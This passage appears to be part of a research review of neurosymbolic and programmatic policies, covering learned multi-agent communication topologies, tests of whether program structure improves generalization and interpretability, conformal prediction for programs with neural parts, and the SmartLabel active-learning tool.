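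*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) extends the approach of Bastani's VIPER to teams of simulated drones. Each drone receives messages from all the others within a fixed range, and a decision tree imitates how it acts on them. In the neurosymbolic transformer, by contrast, the program picks the communication partners and the network picks the actions. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the network 97.9 percent of the time. The trees met 16 of 18 formal requirements when checked with a model checker, a tool that computes whether a system meets such requirements. Their collision probability was 0.3 percent, against a limit of 1 percent.

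Those figures apply to the trees. The formal bound for the original network is too loose to be useful, so Farooq and Iqbal checked the network in 10,000 simulated runs. In those runs, the safety figures they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes code that turns an agent's observations into messages, a task that Inala and colleagues left to a network. A separate network then estimates the state of the whole team with and without those messages, and the language model uses the results to revise the code.

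### Language models as teammates

Teams of language models have a similar problem, because every message adds text that another model has to process. These agents have no positions to filter by, so *DyTopo* (2026) has each one write a short description of what it needs and what it can offer. The system links agents whose descriptions match and repeats this every round. The matched descriptions provide a record of why each link exists.

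Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a graph that another method produced. They remove one link at a time, rerun the agents and measure how much worse the answer gets. Because this is slow, they train a network to predict which links to keep. When they removed links at random from an existing system's graphs, performance usually fell, but a few of the smaller graphs did as well as the original or better.

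*Codebook Agent* (2026) reports that choosing which agents communicate may be much simpler than it looks. After training for reward, the model used only about six different graphs, regardless of its capacity. The method therefore picks a graph from a small stored set, which takes 2.4 milliseconds and cuts the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 21.9 to 33.2 percent.

The same work found that a common way of estimating token use from a graph's structure ranked graphs in the wrong order when checked against the tokens they actually used. Li, He and colleagues likewise warn that removing links doesn't always save tokens, because it changes the prompts and messages that follow. Communication degree is a sensible measure to minimize for robots that share limited bandwidth, but with language models, a program with a lower degree could still use more tokens.

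## Whether program structure improves generalization and interpretability

In his research statement, Bastani claims that programs for controlling agents generalize better and are easier to interpret. He cites the communication paper for interpretability and, for generalization, a 2020 paper he wrote with Inala, Zenna Tavares and Solar-Lezama, in which a learned program steers a car out of a tight parking space.

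### What kind of generalization the papers tested

Generalization can mean learning a task from few examples, doing well on new examples of a familiar kind (such as more photographs from the same collection of facades), or handling cases unlike any in the training data (such as a facade ten times as wide). Success in one sense doesn't imply success in the others. For example, a network trained on a million photographs could complete ordinary facades perfectly and still fail on the wide one.

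The generative papers mainly tested their models on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Young and her co-authors held back some of their digits, facades and folk songs for testing. These tests didn't measure whether the complete system, including its neural networks, can handle a much longer pattern than any in training.

The argument that explicit structure leaves a model less to learn has only indirect support. The program helped on the small facade dataset, but the facade and digit datasets differ in much more than size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of having less data. A direct test would train the same network on 200, 500 and 1,700 facades, with and without the program. Older work on visual puzzles by Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum comes closer to such a test, since its programs needed only six example images.

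Inala and colleagues trained and tested their robot teams on the same kinds of task, with new random starting positions. This appears to be true of the experiment with failing links too, since its best program had four rules instead of two, which suggests that the search was run again for the new conditions. That result is evidence that the method can adapt to unreliable links, but it doesn't show how a program designed for reliable links would perform when they start to fail. Inala and colleagues expect random rules to be robust because an agent can replace a broken link with another chosen at random. Running the original two-rule program with failing links would test this.

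Programs can also depend on details of their training data. The rule for finding the other group uses a distance of 3.41 units, which suits the training layout much as a network's weights do. If the robots in the agent's own group started five units apart, the rule could pick one of them instead.

### The parking study

The parking program is a state machine, with a few modes and rules for switching between them. In an example from *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025), the car drives forward and to the left until it is too close to the car in front, then reverses to the right. It repeats this until it has room to leave, then straightens up. A tighter space may need more repetitions, but the program can stay the same, so one might expect it to generalize.

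To find such a program, the 2020 method alternates between a teacher and a student. The teacher searches for a loop-free sequence of actions that gets the car out. The student fits a state machine to that sequence. The teacher then looks for a new sequence that still works but is closer to what the state machine can do.

Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the test with their own neural policies for comparison. The gap between the two parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 units in the test. They tried each policy from 100 starting positions in each setting.

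| | State machines | Neural policies |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, narrower test gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 training cases | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that solved all 100 test cases | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The neural policies solved slightly more test cases on average, but the programs lost far less of their training performance. A small drop alone doesn't show that a policy generalizes well, because a policy that always fails has no drop. Two of the programs solved every case in both settings, whereas none of the six networks that mastered the training gaps mastered the narrower ones, which is better evidence for programs. Two programs are still little basis for a general claim, and Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that neither kind of policy generalized reliably.

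They also had to write a reward function for the networks, because the original benchmark wasn't designed for reinforcement learning. A different reward might have changed the result, as it did in their racing experiment.

### Cautious drivers and narrow views

Earlier research on a car-racing simulator had found that programs could finish unfamiliar tracks on which neural policies crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. To test this, they changed one number, β, in the reward that the neural policy receives at each moment:

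reward = β · v · cos θ − |v · sin θ| − v · |d|

Here v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre of the track. When the car points straight along the track, θ is 0 and the reward simplifies to v · (β − |d|). Driving faster then increases the reward only while the car is within β of the centre. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 halves that distance, so the policy learns to drive more carefully.

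With β at 1, the neural policies lapped the easier training track in 54 seconds, compared with 61 for the programs, but crashed on both unfamiliar tracks. With β at 0.5, their average lap took 77 seconds, but 76 percent of them finished one unfamiliar track and 69 percent finished the other. On a harder set of tracks, every policy that learned the training track also finished the two new ones.

Those percentages exclude policies that never learned to complete their training track. Only 13 of 30 policies learned the easier training track, and 4 of 15 learned the harder one. About a third of all 30 policies trained on the easier track could finish either of the new tracks. The results with the cautious reward show that neural policies can generalize here, but getting one that does may take several attempts.

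The second experiment used a robot in a grid world. Rajabpour and colleagues trained neural policies on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and tested them on grids of 100 by 100. In earlier work, a network that received the whole grid as input had scored almost zero on all five large tasks. The new network received only the contents of the cells next to the robot and the robot's last action. It scored a perfect 1.00 on four of the five large tasks. The earlier programs had scored only 0.21 and 0.45 on two of those four. On the fifth task, which both kinds of policy had learned only partly on small grids, the network scored 0.04 and the programs scored 0.

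The last action matters because a robot on a staircase has the same view whether it is going up or down. The narrow view encourages strategies that work at any size. In a maze, for example, a robot that can sense only the nearest cells can learn to follow the wall on its right.

Rajabpour and colleagues think programs generalize better partly because they use few inputs. A rule in a program often depends on a single measurement, such as the distance to the car in front. A network normally uses every input it gets, including ones that happen to correlate with the right action in training but not elsewhere. Researchers can remove those inputs from a network too, so a fair comparison requires giving both the same information.

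### Where programs may still have an advantage

Despite these results, Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs generalize better on some problems. They propose tasks that require a data structure such as a stack or queue, which networks have difficulty learning to use. Their example is a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall may not lead to the goal and the agent must remember where it has been.

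They generated the program with FunSearch, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all routes of one length before trying longer ones. The program scored 1.00 on both the 20-by-20 training mazes and 100-by-100 mazes, while a neural policy with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11 respectively.

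This evidence is weaker than it looks from the scores. The neural policy also failed on the training mazes, so the experiment measured a failure to learn rather than a failure to generalize. The comparison also breaks the rule about equal information. Rajabpour and colleagues introduce a task in which the agent can sense only nearby cells, but the FunSearch program could read the full map of walls and the position of the goal. With that information, breadth-first search is a textbook solution. The result also comes from a single run of FunSearch. It does illustrate a strength of programs, which is that once the search finds a correct general algorithm, that algorithm works on mazes of any size.

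Bastani also describes a driving policy from another project, made of several small neural networks, one for each type of road segment, such as a straight or a turn. He and his co-authors proved that each network drives its own segment safely and that the networks are compatible where segments meet. The car can therefore drive safely on any road built from those segments, including roads it has never driven on. The proof doesn't cover roads with a new type of bend.

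### Three meanings of interpretability

"Interpretable" can mean that a person can read the rule, that some inputs provably have no effect on the result, or that a user can change the structure and get a predictable change in the output. The evidence for each meaning is different.

To show that the rules are readable, Inala and colleagues give examples and pictures. In one program for the grid task, a rule picks a random teammate in the direction of the agent's goal, "presumably to perform longer-term path planning". Another favors nearby teammates, presumably to avoid collisions. The rules show how an agent chooses which teammates to contact, but the researchers still had to guess why those choices help.

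Mondal and Jagtap call such rules easy to understand and analyze, and Rajabpour and colleagues say that, intuitively, programs tend to be more interpretable than their neural policies. Neither judgment is based on a test with readers, and the communication paper doesn't include one either. One could test this by showing people the rules, asking them which teammate a robot will contact in a new situation, and comparing their answers with those of people who saw only the network's attention weights.

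A short program can still be hard to understand. One of the racing programs, slightly rearranged, looks like this:

```
if |track position| < 0.001 then target = 0.44
else target = 0.40

output = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
       + 0.01 * (sum of recent differences from target)
       + 48.79 * (previous rpm - latest rpm)
```

A reader can work out that the program sets a slightly higher target engine speed (rpm) near the centre of the track. But even an engineer who recognizes the program as a standard type of controller would struggle to tell from the code whether the car will make it around a sharp bend.

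In the neurosymbolic transformer, an agent's action depends on its own state and on a weighted sum of messages, Σ αⱼmⱼ. The weight αⱼ is exactly 0 for every teammate j that the program didn't select, so that teammate's message cannot affect the action.

This guarantee covers only messages, so an unselected robot can still affect the agent's action. If it moves closer, the program may select it instead of another robot, which may change the action. Information can also travel indirectly. In the task with two rounds of messages, robot C can send a message to B in the first round, and B's message to A in the second round can depend on it. C can then affect A's action even though A never contacted C.

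The evidence that people can usefully edit the structure is clearest in the generative work, where a user can change a rhyme scheme and have the system write a new poem. This works partly because the network that writes each example learns from many different structures, so an edited one is usually close to something it has already seen. The robots' network, however, retrains with one fixed program. A person could easily change 3.41 to 5 in the rule, but the network would then receive a different selection of messages and might need more training. It performed poorly before retraining in the original experiments, which suggests that this is a real concern.

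### Guarantees for a program with neural parts

In later work, Bastani uses program structure for another purpose: to calculate how a neural network's mistakes could affect the final answer. Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, start from conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers. If the model gives each answer y to an input x a score g(x, y), the set is

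C(x) = {y : g(x, y) ≥ τ}

The method chooses the threshold τ using labelled examples that the model didn't see in training. It sets τ low enough that C(x) contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − ε, or at least 90 percent for ε = 0.1. A poor model can satisfy the guarantee too, but its sets will be large.

Ramalingam and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that counts the people within 300 pixels of the left edge of a photograph. A neural network finds the people, and code filters and counts them. In their example, two people are in that area, but the network misses one, so the ordinary program returns 1.

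With prediction sets, the network instead marks each detection as certain or possible. One certain person and two possible people lie within 300 pixels of the edge. The program carries this uncertainty through its filter and sum, and returns a range of 1 to 3. Running a program on sets of values is called abstract interpretation.

The researchers can also calibrate the whole program directly by measuring how far its ordinary answers usually are from the true counts on labelled photographs. If a margin of one is enough, the ordinary answer of 1 becomes a range of 0 to 2. The overlap of the two ranges is 1 to 2, which is narrower than either and contains the true answer. If each range misses the truth at most 5 percent of the time, the overlap misses it at most 10 percent.

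Passing sets through the code doesn't require the complete program in advance, as direct calibration does, so a team could calibrate an object detector once and use it in many programs. But it produces wider ranges. In tests on lists of handwritten digits, its ranges were on average 1.52 times as large as those from combining the two methods, compared with 1.23 times for direct calibration alone.

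All the methods produced ranges that contained the true answer more often than the required 90 percent of the time, but some of the ranges were too wide to be useful. For the largest digit in a list, the combined method returned an average of 6.16 possible values out of ten. The researchers had deliberately added noise to about 80 percent of the images. The combined method did better when counting how many times the digit 2 appeared, averaging 2.36 possible values.

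The basic guarantee applies only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Calibrating the program on daytime photographs, for example, would guarantee nothing about photographs taken at night. Bastani and his co-authors have developed ways to detect such a shift, including training a classifier to tell the old inputs from the new ones. If the classifier succeeds, the inputs have changed, but it can miss some changes. Other methods adjust the prediction sets for certain kinds of shift, and Bastani writes that these can be combined with the guarantees for whole programs.

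### Finding the program a user intended

Even a perfect guarantee about a network's mistakes is of little use if the program isn't the one the user intended. In *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025), Barnaby, Chen, Bastani and colleagues point out that people who can't code have difficulty checking a program by reading it. Their tool, SmartLabel, instead has the user answer questions about examples until it can identify the intended program.

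Suppose a user wants to count the transactions above 5 dollars in a handwritten ledger. The first four amounts are a 3, a digit that could be 0 or 8, a digit that could be 6 or 9, and a 7. The user reads the second digit as 0 and gives the correct count, 2. If the network reads it as 8, the correct program returns 3, and an ordinary synthesizer rejects the program because its output doesn't match the user's count.

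SmartLabel keeps every program that could return 2 given the possible readings. This saves the correct program but also leaves wrong ones, so the tool has to ask another question. For four candidate programs, the possibilities are:

| Program counts amounts that are | Possible counts at first | Possible counts if the second digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Greater than 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Greater than 6 and less than 9 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
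| Less than 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Greater than 2 and less than 8 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

The tool chooses a question by comparing the least helpful answers the user could give. Asking about the second digit eliminates one program if the answer is 0 and two if it is 8. Asking about the third digit eliminates none if the answer is 9, so the tool asks about the second. The user answers 0, which eliminates the program that counts amounts between 6 and 9. SmartLabel keeps asking for digits or for the correct output on new examples until all the remaining programs are equivalent.

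The number of possible readings grows quickly with the number of images. Five images with four possible labels each have 4⁵, or 1,024, readings. SmartLabel considers fewer of them by working backwards from the user's answer. For example, the program that counts amounts below 4 can return 2 only if the second digit is 0, so SmartLabel doesn't need to consider 8 when it checks that program.

SmartLabel found the intended program for 98 percent of 112 tasks in image editing, image search and arithmetic with handwritten digits, after an average of 4.9 rounds of questions. Earlier active-learning methods found it for at most 65 percent. These figures don't measure whether people understand the programs, but they suggest that a user may be able to get the right one without reading any code.
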